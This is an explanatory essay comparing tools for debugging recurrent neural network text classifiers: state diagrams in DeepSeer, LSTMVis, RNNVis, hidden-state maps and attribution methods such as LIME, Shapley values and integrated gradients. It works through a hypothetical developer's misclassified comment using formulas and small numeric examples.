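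The ranking depends only on frequency, so a flip that the network reverses two words later counts as much as one that decides the final label. A flip at the start of a sentence also counts as much, even though intermediate predictions may mean little there.

### Possible buggy patterns

To look for faults, DeepSeer divides the training texts into those the network classified correctly, $S_c$, and those it got wrong, $S_f$. It searches the traces in each set for frequent patterns. A pattern is "possibly buggy" if it occurs in $S_f$ but not in $S_c$. DeepSeer lists the most frequent of these first.

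The search uses an algorithm called TKS, which Fournier-Viger, Gomariz and colleagues (2013), in *TKS*, designed for finding the $k$ most frequent patterns in a collection of sequences. A pattern $p_1, \dots, p_m$ occurs in a trace $s_1, \dots, s_n$ if there are positions $i_1 < \dots < i_m$ such that

$$s_{i_1} = p_1, \; \dots, \; s_{i_m} = p_m$$

A pattern's support is the number of traces in which it occurs. With older algorithms, the user must set a minimum support, which is hard to choose well because too high a minimum returns nothing and too low a minimum returns too many patterns. With TKS, the user chooses $k$ instead. The algorithm starts with a minimum of zero, collects $k$ patterns, and then raises the minimum to the lowest support among them. Adding a state to a pattern can never increase its support, so once a pattern falls below the minimum, TKS can skip every longer pattern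 that begins with it.

The definition requires the states to appear in order, but they need not be adjacent. The pattern "39, 22" occurs in any comment that visits State 39 and later State 22, even if fifty words separate them. TKS in the open-source library SPMF allows gaps of any length by default, but a user can limit or forbid them, according to SPMF's *Mining Top-K Sequential Patterns Using the TKS Algorithm*. The setting matters to a developer because a pattern without gaps corresponds to a phrase, while one with long gaps may join two unrelated parts of a comment.

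The rule for picking out buggy patterns has a statistical weakness. Suppose a network classifies 100 comments and gets ten wrong, and consider three patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong comments containing it | Correct comments containing it | Possibly buggy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which causes errors | 6 | 1 | No |
| B, harmless and rare | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| C, harmless and common | 5 | 45 | No |

Pattern B comes from a phrase that only one commenter used, in a comment that the network got wrong for another reason. Any harmless pattern that occurs in a single comment has a one-in-ten chance of appearing among the errors, so 200 such patterns would produce about 20 false alarms. There are many rare patterns because 40 abstract states allow 64,000 sequences of three states and 2.56 million of four. Pattern A causes most of the errors, but a single comment that contains it and that the network got right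 is enough to remove it.

Sorting by frequency puts patterns like B near the bottom of the list, so a small $k$ may exclude them. A small $k$ may also leave no patterns at all, because the most frequent patterns among the errors are mostly ordinary ones, like C, that also occur in the about 95,000 correct comments in Alice's training set, and the rule discards those. Finding patterns that no correct comment contains requires searching rarer ones. If comments with a certain pattern are wrong half the time, ten times the average rate, and the pattern occurs in ten comments, the chance that all ten are wrong, as the rule requires, is only 1 in 1,024.

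Wang and colleagues also run TKS on the correct comments, so they may be using a looser rule that only requires a pattern to be missing from the $k$ most frequent patterns of $S_c$. That rule might keep pattern A, as well as a harmless pattern that ranked just inside the top $k$ among the errors and just outside it among the correct comments.

A better ranking would use how surprising each pattern's error rate is, given how often the pattern occurs. If one comment in ten is misclassified, a harmless pattern that occurs in seven comments would have at least six errors about 6 times in a million, while a harmless pattern that occurs in one comment would have an error one time in ten. Pattern A would then rank far above pattern B. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the same point about single words in *Competency Problems*. They note that ranking words strictly by their association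 with a label would return words that occur only once, and they propose a test that accounts for the number of occurrences.

Alice's suspicion about punctuation comes from this list, which includes "...", "!!!" and "???". But DeepSeer compares sequences of abstract states, not strings of characters. Some of the 95,000 correctly classified online comments almost certainly contain "!!!". Under the strict rule, they lack only the particular route through the diagram that accompanied "!!!" in the misclassified comments, and that route may depend on the words before it. Alice could check her inference by searching the table for "!!!" and comparing the error rate among the results with the overall 5 per cent, but in the scenario she goes straight to planning a repair.

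### The comment with "quarters"

Alice filters the test data for errors, finds the comment with "ugly head" and "quarters", and copies it into the text box. She infers from the colours that the network detected an insult but quickly lost that information.

The comment itself makes this reading doubtful. Zhang's slides, *Interactive Debugging and Testing Support for Deep Learning*, quote the comment as far as "ugly head", which is part of the idiom "raises its ugly head" and refers to a political issue, not a person. The insults come earlier, where the writer calls someone naive, disingenuous and silly. The network may have turned negative at "ugly head" because "ugly" is usually an insult, in which case its intermediate prediction matched the human label partly by accident. Forgetting "ugly head" would then not be a fault, and the question would be why the earlier insults had so little effect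 on the final label.

Alice looks for the cause in the word "quarters" instead. She relies on its 27-to-1 label count and on the abstract state at that word, State 22, which is positive. She considers the label imbalance one reason for the error, while Zhang says in the talk that it is very likely the root cause.

Chance alone could easily produce such a count when so few comments are negative, and the test from Gardner and colleagues gives the right answer only if it allows for this. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences carry a given label, the test computes

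$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word has no connection with the label. Gardner and colleagues give every label an equal share, because they argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the answer. With $p_0 = 0.5$, "quarters" scores 4.9, which looks like strong evidence. But in a training set that is 92 per cent positive, a sufficiently common neutral word would also get a high score. *CKBP v2* (2023), which applies the test to a collection of commonsense statements, sets $p_0$ to the label's share of the whole collection and ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times. With $p_0 = 0.92$, "quarters" scores only 0.85, well within the range of chance.

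Alice learns little from the colour of State 22, because it reflects the intermediate predictions she is trying to explain. Most of the nodes are blue, and a network that had lost information about the earlier insults and returned to its usual prediction would also enter a blue state.

"Quarters" could still be the cause, since a network can pick up a false cue from little data. A more direct check, which the scenario does not include, would be for Alice to replace "quarters" with another neutral noun in the text box and run the comment again. If the prediction still turned positive at the same place, the word would not be the cause. If it stayed negative with several different nouns, her explanation would be much more convincing, even without retraining.

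Alice finishes with three plans. One is to switch to an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that lets a network directly use its earlier hidden states instead of relying only on the latest one.

| Planned change | What DeepSeer displayed | What Alice inferred | What retraining would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the punctuation | "...", "!!!" and "???" among the possible buggy patterns | The network uses punctuation as a cue | Fewer errors on comments that had contained it, and no new ones where it had signalled real anger |
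| Collect more comments with "quarters" to balance the labels | 27 positive comments and one negative; a positive State 22 | The network treats the word as a sign of a positive comment | More improvement than from equally many new negative comments without the word |
| Use an LSTM with attention | A return to "positive" after "ugly head" | The network forgets insults | Fewer errors on comments with early insults than after retraining the old design from a new random start |

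Wang and colleagues did not carry out any of these changes, so the scenario shows how someone might use DeepSeer but not whether the diagnoses were right. DeepSeer diagnoses problems but does not repair them. It analyses one network at a time, and Wang and colleagues leave comparing a network before and after a repair to future work. Xie and colleagues did retrain the networks they set out to repair.

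Alice also never finds out why accuracy falls from 95 per cent on the training data to 89 per cent on the test data, though that was why she opened DeepSeer. DeepSeer finds possible buggy patterns only in training errors, and its count for "quarters" also describes the training set. To explain the drop, she would have to look for patterns in the test errors and check which are rare or absent in the training data.

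## Tools that show hidden states without a state machine

DeepSeer groups the hidden states before a developer sees them. If a group combines states that the network treats differently, the diagram doesn't show this, so Alice could not tell whether her network really treats "hypocrisy" and "suck it up" alike. Other tools display the recorded numbers and leave the grouping to the analyst, who guesses what some part of the hidden state responds to and checks the guess against more text. These tools discard less information, and the analyst can drop a bad grouping at once instead of fitting a new model, but there is far more to look at.

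### Colouring text by one unit

The simplest display shows the value of a single unit, which is one number in the hidden state or, in an LSTM, the cell state. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs on either *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel's source code to predict the next character. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one unit, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

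Some units have an obvious role. One starts high at the beginning of each line and falls with every character until the line ends, so it counts line length. Others switch on inside quotation marks, code comments or the brackets after an "if". The quotation unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100 characters.

The line counter is consistent with how well the network predicts line breaks. *War and Peace* has a line break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted these breaks clearly better than a model that used only the previous 20 characters. So the network must keep some record of its position in the line, but not necessarily in this unit. Colouring shows only that a unit's value correlates with some feature of the text. Showing that the network uses the unit would require changing its value and checking whether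 the predictions change.

Units this clear are rare. Karpathy and colleagues report several without saying what share of the units they make up, but Karpathy has elsewhere estimated about 5 per cent, which would be 13 units out of 256. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a single unit in a large language model can very rarely be matched to a single concept, because concepts correspond to patterns across many units. Researchers now often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the units' values as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. They hope that each entry will have one meaning. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) does this for a small state-space model, a type of network that also carries a running state, and turns 768 values into 12,288.

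A state diagram can easily hide a unit with a clear role. Suppose two unrelated hidden states differ by 0.5 on each of 256 units, so the distance between them is 8. Two hidden states that differ only in the quotation unit are at most 2 apart, so a method that groups by distance may well put them in the same abstract state. A diagram would also cut the line counter's smooth decline into a few steps.

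Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was nearly open (above 0.9) or nearly shut (below 0.1). Some forget gates were almost always nearly open, so their cells could hold content for a very long time. Someone who suspects a network forgets too quickly would want these measurements, but DeepSeer can't provide them because it records hidden states and not gates.

### Searching for a pattern with LSTMVis

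Looking through units one at a time is slow. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents an interactive tool that starts from a phrase and finds the units that react to it. The tool draws each unit as a line across the words of a text, with the unit's value as the height. An early prototype used a heatmap with one row per unit, but this drew attention to neighbouring rows even though the order of the units has no meaning.

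The search is easiest to follow on a small example. Here are invented values for four units on part of a sentence:

| Word | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saw | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| little | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| prince | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (full stop) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The analyst selects "a little prince" and sets a threshold $\ell$, say 0.3. A unit is "on" wherever its value is at least $\ell$, and the tool keeps the units that are on throughout the phrase, here A, B and C. The analyst can also require the units to be off just before the phrase, which removes B, and just after it, which removes C. This leaves only A, which turns on at the first word of the phrase and off right after the last.

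LSTMVis next looks for other passages with the same pattern. Call the selected set of units $S_1$. For a passage from position $a$ to position $b$, the tool collects

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

where $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at position $t$. It ranks passages by how many units $S_1$ and $S_2$ share, and breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer extra units. With A, B and C selected, a passage that keeps exactly those three on ranks above one that also keeps D on. The analyst sees the top 50 passages and judges what they have in common.

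Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", the displayed matches were all noun phrases, although they began with different words. Selecting "has invited" returned mostly verb phrases. In a separate analysis outside the tool, they computed the set of active units for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated collection and reduced the sets to two dimensions with principal component analysis. The two kinds of phrase fell into largely separate regions.

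This follow-up is more convincing than the retrieved examples because it covers every phrase, not just the best matches. It doesn't show how much the network has learned about grammar, because noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, and even an untrained network reacts differently to different words. The same plot for an untrained network would be a useful comparison.

The tool has also helped with debugging. A researcher used it on a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA and noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. A state diagram would not reveal either fault, because it shows which hidden states are similar, not which units the network uses.

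Strobelt and colleagues considered starting from an overview, as DeepSeer does, but decided against it. In their experience, projections and summary statistics showed few interpretable patterns in large datasets. They also tried filtering the units automatically but found the results harder to interpret. Their display becomes hard to read above about 500 units.

Strobelt and colleagues did not run a controlled test of whether LSTMVis helps people find faults. Instead, they put it online in June 2016 and tracked its use. The site had about 5,600 visitors in the first week and 19,500 page views after 300 days, and 95 programmers copied the code to modify it. Other groups used the tool to study models of business processes and vague language in privacy policies. But only about 10 per cent of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video.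 These figures show that people were interested in the tool, but they don't measure whether it helped people understand their networks. The user study by Wang and colleagues did not test this either, because it compared DeepSeer with a tool that scores input words.

### Average responses in RNNVis

In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Ming, Cao and colleagues found that nearly every word changes nearly every unit, and that one unit may respond strongly to many words. Their tool, RNNVis, therefore summarises how all the units respond to all the words.

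It measures a response by the change in the hidden state, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. If the network starts from $h_0 = 0$ and $u_i$ holds the output layer's weights for label $i$, the label's final score is a sum of such changes:

$$u_i \cdot h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i \cdot (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The same word can cause different changes in different contexts, so RNNVis averages the change over all $n_w$ occurrences of a word $w$:

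$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t \,:\, x_t = w} (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The result is a list with one expected response for each unit. The toy network has only one unit, and its expected response is +1 to "great", −1 to "dull" and 0 to everything else.

RNNVis treats these expected responses as link weights in a bipartite graph that connects each word to each unit. A co-clustering algorithm then groups the words and the units at the same time, pairing each group of units with the words that affect it most. On screen, each unit is a small square, and the squares in one group form a rectangle that Ming and colleagues call a memory chip. Each group of words appears as a word cloud, and wider lines between chips and clouds show stronger average responses.

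For an LSTM trained on newspaper text, one cloud contained prepositions such as "with" and "for", and another contained "would", "could" and "should". Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. LSTMVis could miss one of them because it counts a unit as on only when its value is high.

An average can hide the cases that matter most for debugging. If "great" raises a unit by 1 in nine uses out of ten and lowers it by 1 in the tenth, after "not", the expected response is 0.8, and the word looks simply positive. RNNVis partly addresses this by plotting how much the response varies and by showing how each word in a single sentence changes each group of units. In a network trained on restaurant reviews, "though" caused a larger shift towards negative in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than when the two halves were swapped. The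 sentence view shows changes within a sentence but doesn't add up transitions across a dataset, so Wang and colleagues' criticism that RNNVis doesn't capture transitions between hidden states is only partly right.

The restaurant network, a GRU with 50 units and 88.6 per cent test accuracy, also provides a full debugging case, from symptom to retraining. One of the co-authors noticed that strong negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the word clouds, checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data by repeating examples and retrained the network, "worst" and "bad" appeared in the negative cloud and test accuracy rose to 91.9 per cent. Counting the labels would have revealed the imbalance without any visualisation, but the missing words suggested that it mattered. The size of the improvement is less certain,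 because the balancing may also have changed the test reviews, in which case the two scores would not be comparable.

Ming and colleagues then showed both networks to four people with machine-learning experience and asked which performed better. All four chose correctly, which would happen one time in sixteen if they were guessing. One had at first mistaken the memory chips for layers of the network.

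### Grouping units and grouping hidden states

DeepSeer groups a network's hidden states, while RNNVis groups its units. In the table for "a little prince", each row is the complete hidden state at one moment and each column is one unit over time. DeepSeer's state abstraction would put the rows after "a", "little" and "prince" together, because they are close to one another, and leave the other two rows as a second group. RNNVis might put the columns for units A and C together, because both units rise sharply at "a".

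For 100,000 comments of twenty words each, DeepSeer would have to sort two million rows, while RNNVis would have only as many columns as the network has units.

Wang and colleagues use "hidden states" for both single units and whole hidden vectors. They write that recurrent networks have hundreds or thousands of hidden states, too many to display one by one, and that DeepSeer solves this by clustering similar ones. But the hundreds or thousands are units, and DeepSeer clusters vectors. Strobelt and colleagues also call a single unit a hidden state, which may be the source of the confusion.

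Only groups of rows can form a state machine, because a state machine must be in one state at a time. Every group of units has values after every word, so an arrow from one memory chip to another could not mean that the network had moved from the first to the second.

### A map of whole hidden states

A tool can also show whole hidden states without grouping them. In *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021) draw each hidden state as a point on a flat map. They place the points with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours close but does not preserve longer distances. Each point's colour shows the intermediate prediction, and a sentence appears as a line from point to point.

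One of their networks was an LSTM with 100 units that classified film reviews with 85 per cent accuracy. The hidden states from 100 reviews formed a continuous band from negative to positive, with uncertain predictions in between. A state diagram would have divided this band into separate states, and a reader couldn't have told that the divisions were arbitrary.

The tool also reveals suspicious words. In one review, the prediction jumped to strongly positive at an actress's name, although nothing earlier in the sentence was favourable. In another, the prediction was correctly negative for the first half but turned positive when the reviewer mentioned an actor and praised a different film. The review ended with "academy award winner", so no later words could correct the error. DeepSeer's coloured words would show the same changes, so the map adds little in these two cases.

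A map of the hidden states is more informative when the analyst colours the points by the correct label. A second network sorted news articles into five topics with 93 per cent accuracy. One region of its map contained articles it had labelled as currency news, but many of them were about crude oil or grain. The errors were concentrated in that region, which suggests that the network had not learned to separate these topics, rather than that a few odd words had misled it.

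The lines on the map can mislead because t-SNE distorts lengths. In one review, a step that looked long on the map was shorter in the original space than another that looked less pronounced. Garcia and colleagues therefore add a bar chart of the true distance between each hidden state and the next, and label the words that cause the largest jumps. They tested the tool only through their own examples.

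Researchers still use displays of this kind, including for inputs that are not words. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* (2026) uses principal components, t-SNE and a heatmap of the units to examine a 64-unit LSTM, which is part of a model of how materials respond to loads. Unlike a transition table, these methods don't require inputs from a finite list of symbols. But the plots show averages over all the test simulations, so they can't explain an error in any one of them.

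### The "quarters" comment without a state diagram

Alice's diagram could not tell her whether the comment turned positive at "quarters" because of a spurious cue or because of fading memory. Each of the three interactive tools would give her evidence that the diagram does not:

| Tool | What Alice would examine | Sign of a spurious cue | Sign of fading memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMVis | The units that switch on at the insults | They stay on until "quarters" and drop there | They decline over the words before it |
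| RNNVis | The expected response to "quarters" | A strong push towards "positive" | A response like that to other neutral nouns |
| Map of hidden states | The distance moved at each word | One large jump at "quarters" | Many small steps |

None of these signs would be conclusive. A unit that switches off may have passed its information to other units, and the expected response would be based on only 28 training comments. Still, the tools keep the size and timing of each change, which DeepSeer discards when it replaces a hidden state with its group number.

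The state diagram is more useful than these tools when Alice doesn't yet have a suspicion to test. To use LSTMVis, she must first choose a phrase. The map of hidden states becomes crowded long before it holds the two million points of a training set like hers. RNNVis gives an overview without a starting phrase, but its word clouds omit word order, so they can't show that a certain sequence often precedes an error. DeepSeer can list frequent routes through the diagram that she would not have thought to look for. It can also count the comments that took a given route, whereas LSTMVis would return the 50 closest matches whether the pattern was rare or common.

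## Explaining a prediction from the input words

DeepSeer, LSTMVis and RNNVis require access to a network's hidden states. The argument for ignoring these states is that people mostly want to know which changes to the input would change the output. Anyone who can run the model can test this by altering the input and running it again. Scoring each part of an input by its effect on the prediction is called attribution.

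Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that an explanation method should treat every model as a black box, so that it also works on future models and lets developers compare different designs. One of their examples is a support vector machine, which has no hidden states to group. It tells newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but their method showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those are about atheism.

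### How LIME works

The method is called LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the model near one text with a much simpler model. Let $f(z)$ be the probability that the network gives to a label for text $z$, and let $z'$ be a list with one entry for each distinct word of the original text $x$, equal to 1 if $z$ still contains the word and 0 if not. LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises

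$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for texts closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, $g$ is a constant plus a weight for each word that is present, and $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ words to have a weight. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Pick at random how many of the $d$ distinct words to delete, then pick the words at random and delete every copy of them.
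2. Run the network on what remains and record the probability.
3. Weight the result by its closeness to the original text.
4. Repeat, by default until there are 5,000 samples.
5. Select $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and fit their weights by least squares.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the closeness weight in the standard code. If a sample lacks $s$ of the $d$ words, its weight is

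$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

with a default width $\nu$ of 0.25. A text that has lost half its words gets a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters gets 0.14. Because LIME deletes all copies of a word together, the two uses of "dull" in "Great cast but dull, dull script" would share one score.

### A negated phrase

Suppose a network handles negation correctly, unlike the toy network, and LIME has to explain why it labels the review "not bad" as positive. There are only four possible versions of the text:

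| Text | Probability of "positive" | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 | 1 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| (empty) | 0.6 | 0.0003 |

Let each version occur once. The linear model has three numbers to choose, so it can match the first three rows almost exactly, and the fourth hardly counts. The fit is

$$g = -0.3 + 0.8\,[\text{not}] + 0.4\,[\text{bad}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The weights are accurate for this review, since deleting "bad" does lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.5. But LIME would display "bad" as a favourable word, and a developer who applied the weight for "not" to the review "not good" would expect it to push the prediction towards positive. No single weight can describe "bad" here, because adding it raises the probability by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.5 when "not" is absent.

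LIME's inventors found the same problem with an LSTM that classifies reviews. In *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), they instead explain a prediction with a rule, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the label is positive". They build the rule one word at a time and test it by replacing the other words in the text with similar ones. They accept the rule once they are confident that the label stays the same in at least 95 per cent of the altered texts. A rule shows when it applies, but not how much each word contributes.

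The weights also depend on the width $\nu$. If all four rows count equally, the weight for "not" falls to 0.35 and the weight for "bad" changes sign, to −0.05. Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal for the word "came", which had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling also adds uncertainty.

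### Shapley values

The equal-weight scores of 0.35 and −0.05 are also the Shapley values of the two words. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a text, start with no words, add them one at a time, credit each word with the change it causes, and average over every possible order. "Not" changes the probability by −0.1 if it comes first and by 0.8 if it comes second, which averages to 0.35. For a set $F$ of words, the value of word $i$ is

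$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores plus the model's output for the empty text must equal the prediction. A missing word must score zero. If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall. They also show that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its hand-picked closeness weights.

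Despite these guarantees, Shapley values still handle negation poorly. The score of −0.05 makes "bad" look irrelevant, although the word has a large effect in both contexts. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A sentence of twenty distinct words has 1,048,576 possible subsets, so practical versions use a sample of them.

### Integrated gradients

Deleting words produces fragments unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of deletion methods in general. An alternative is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the numbers in a word's vector change. The gradient suits recurrent networks better than LIME does because it gives each occurrence of a word its own score.

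A plain gradient can miss an important input if the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ alone produced the output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $\bar x$ to the actual input:

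$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros for each word, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for the entries in its vector. All the scores add up to $F(x) - F(\bar x)$. The calculation takes 20 to 300 calls to the network and requires access to gradients. It can still give the network unfamiliar inputs, since a word vector shrunk to a third of its length usually corresponds to no word.

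Integrated gradients would give "not" a score of 0 and "great" a score of 1 for the toy network's wrong answer to "Not great". These scores point to the fault, which is that "not" has no effect.

Reasonable methods can still give different answers. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also claimed that integrated gradients are the only method with certain properties. Other researchers later found counterexamples to these claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

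### Scoring phrases in an LSTM

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, give up the black-box approach in order to score whole phrases. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits an LSTM's hidden state after each word into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the contribution of the chosen phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ is everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. Applying the output layer's weights to the final $\beta_T$ gives the phrase's score.

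The difficulty is that an LSTM multiplies gates by content, and both depend on the phrase and on its context. The method first rewrites each gate and each piece of new content as a sum of separate contributions. For two contributions inside a tanh function, the share of the first is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$

which is a Shapley value for two players. Multiplying out the sums then gives many small products. Those that involve only the phrase go into $\beta_t$ and the rest go into $\gamma_t$. The two parts add up to the hidden state, but the division between them is an approximation, so it can't give a phrase's exact effect on the label, as *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes.

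In a review containing "used to be my favorite", the older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. It can also isolate the effect of combining "not" with "bad" by subtracting the scores of the two words from the score of "not bad". LIME's linear model has no term for this effect.

Murdoch and colleagues also looked at film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74 out of 1 at separating the positive phrases from the negative ones, compared with 0.61 for plain gradients and 0.33 for integrated gradients. However, people had labelled the phrases, so a method does better on this test when it agrees with human readers. If a faulty network treats a phrase differently from a human reader, an accurate explanation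 should disagree with the human label.

### Training examples instead of words

Word scores don't show where a network picked up a bad habit. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) adapted from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the error on one test example would change if a given training example had been absent. Retraining the network without each example in turn would be far too slow. For a training example $z$ among $n$, they estimate the change in the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises, as

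$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradients $\nabla L$ are taken with respect to the network's weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it accounts for how strongly the other examples limit changes to the weights.

The same approach can also estimate the change in the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, fitted by least squares to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The weight is their mean, 4. Removing the 10 would lower the weight by 2, but the influence estimate is a fall of $(10 - 4)/4 = 1.5$. The gap shrinks as the number of examples grows.

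The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is generally untrue of neural networks. Koh and Liang found that their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits and were still useful for a convolutional image network. They did not test recurrent networks. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text classifiers.

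Alice could use influence functions to check her theory about "quarters". If the 27 positive comments containing the word were among the training comments that contributed most to the error, that would be better evidence than the 27-to-1 count. *RNNRepair* also links errors to training examples, but it does so through shared abstract states. These show that the network processed two texts similarly, but they don't show that one affected the prediction on the other.

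### Recent tests on sequence models

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a trained network, so researchers usually test an attribution method by removing the highest-scoring inputs and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the several versions of this test aren't equivalent. *DeepFaith* (2025), whose experiments include LSTM text classifiers, reports ten measures.

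Integrated gradients do well in recent comparisons, and LIME does badly. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to test a recurrent model, a transformer and a model combining recurrence with attention on three tasks. Integrated gradients beat LIME in all nine combinations of model and task, and a sampled version of Shapley values in seven. LIME did worse than random scores in three. But they may have underrated LIME, because they gave it only 200 samples per explanation, far below the default of 5,000. They used fewer samples to save time. Even with 200, explaining all 137,778 predictions on one task would take an estimated 64 hours, compared with about 1,600 at the default setting.

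Scores can also change when a developer retrains the network. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied LSTMs that predict from sensor readings how many more cycles an aircraft engine will last. Replacing the top-scoring fifth of the inputs with zeros moved the prediction by about 36 cycles for integrated gradients and 35 for occlusion, which scores inputs by setting a few at a time to zero. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the rankings from the two networks had correlations of only 0.63 and 0.56. The explanations may be unreliable, or the two networks may rely on different readings. Either way, a developer should repeat the analysis after retraining.

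An older experiment matters here because it used a network that was a finite-state machine by design. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of two LSTMs by hand so that both detected certain pairs of letters in a string, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. One simulated a state machine and the other used counters, but they classified every string identically. Hao then removed the highest-scoring letter again and again until no pair was left:

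| Order of removal | Share of letters removed, counter network | Share removed, state-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 43% | 43% |
| Occlusion | 62% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| Random | 96% | 96% |

Integrated gradients were nearly perfect on one network but nearly useless on the other, a state machine that a state diagram would have described exactly. Occlusion did better on the state machine, but its scores were still misleading, because replacing a letter with zeros sent the network back to its start state, which also erased the effect of all the earlier letters.

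### Word scores and traces

Attribution could measure how changing the input affects the prediction, which Alice's trace doesn't do. The trace shows that the comment turned positive at "quarters". LIME would show how the final probability changes, on average, when "quarters" is missing. If the prediction moved sharply towards negative, the word would be a likely cause, whatever the state diagram looked like. Alice can make such changes by hand in DeepSeer's text box, but LIME makes thousands automatically. Integrated gradients don't measure the effect of removing any one word, although their total equals the measured difference in the model's output between the comment and the baseline.

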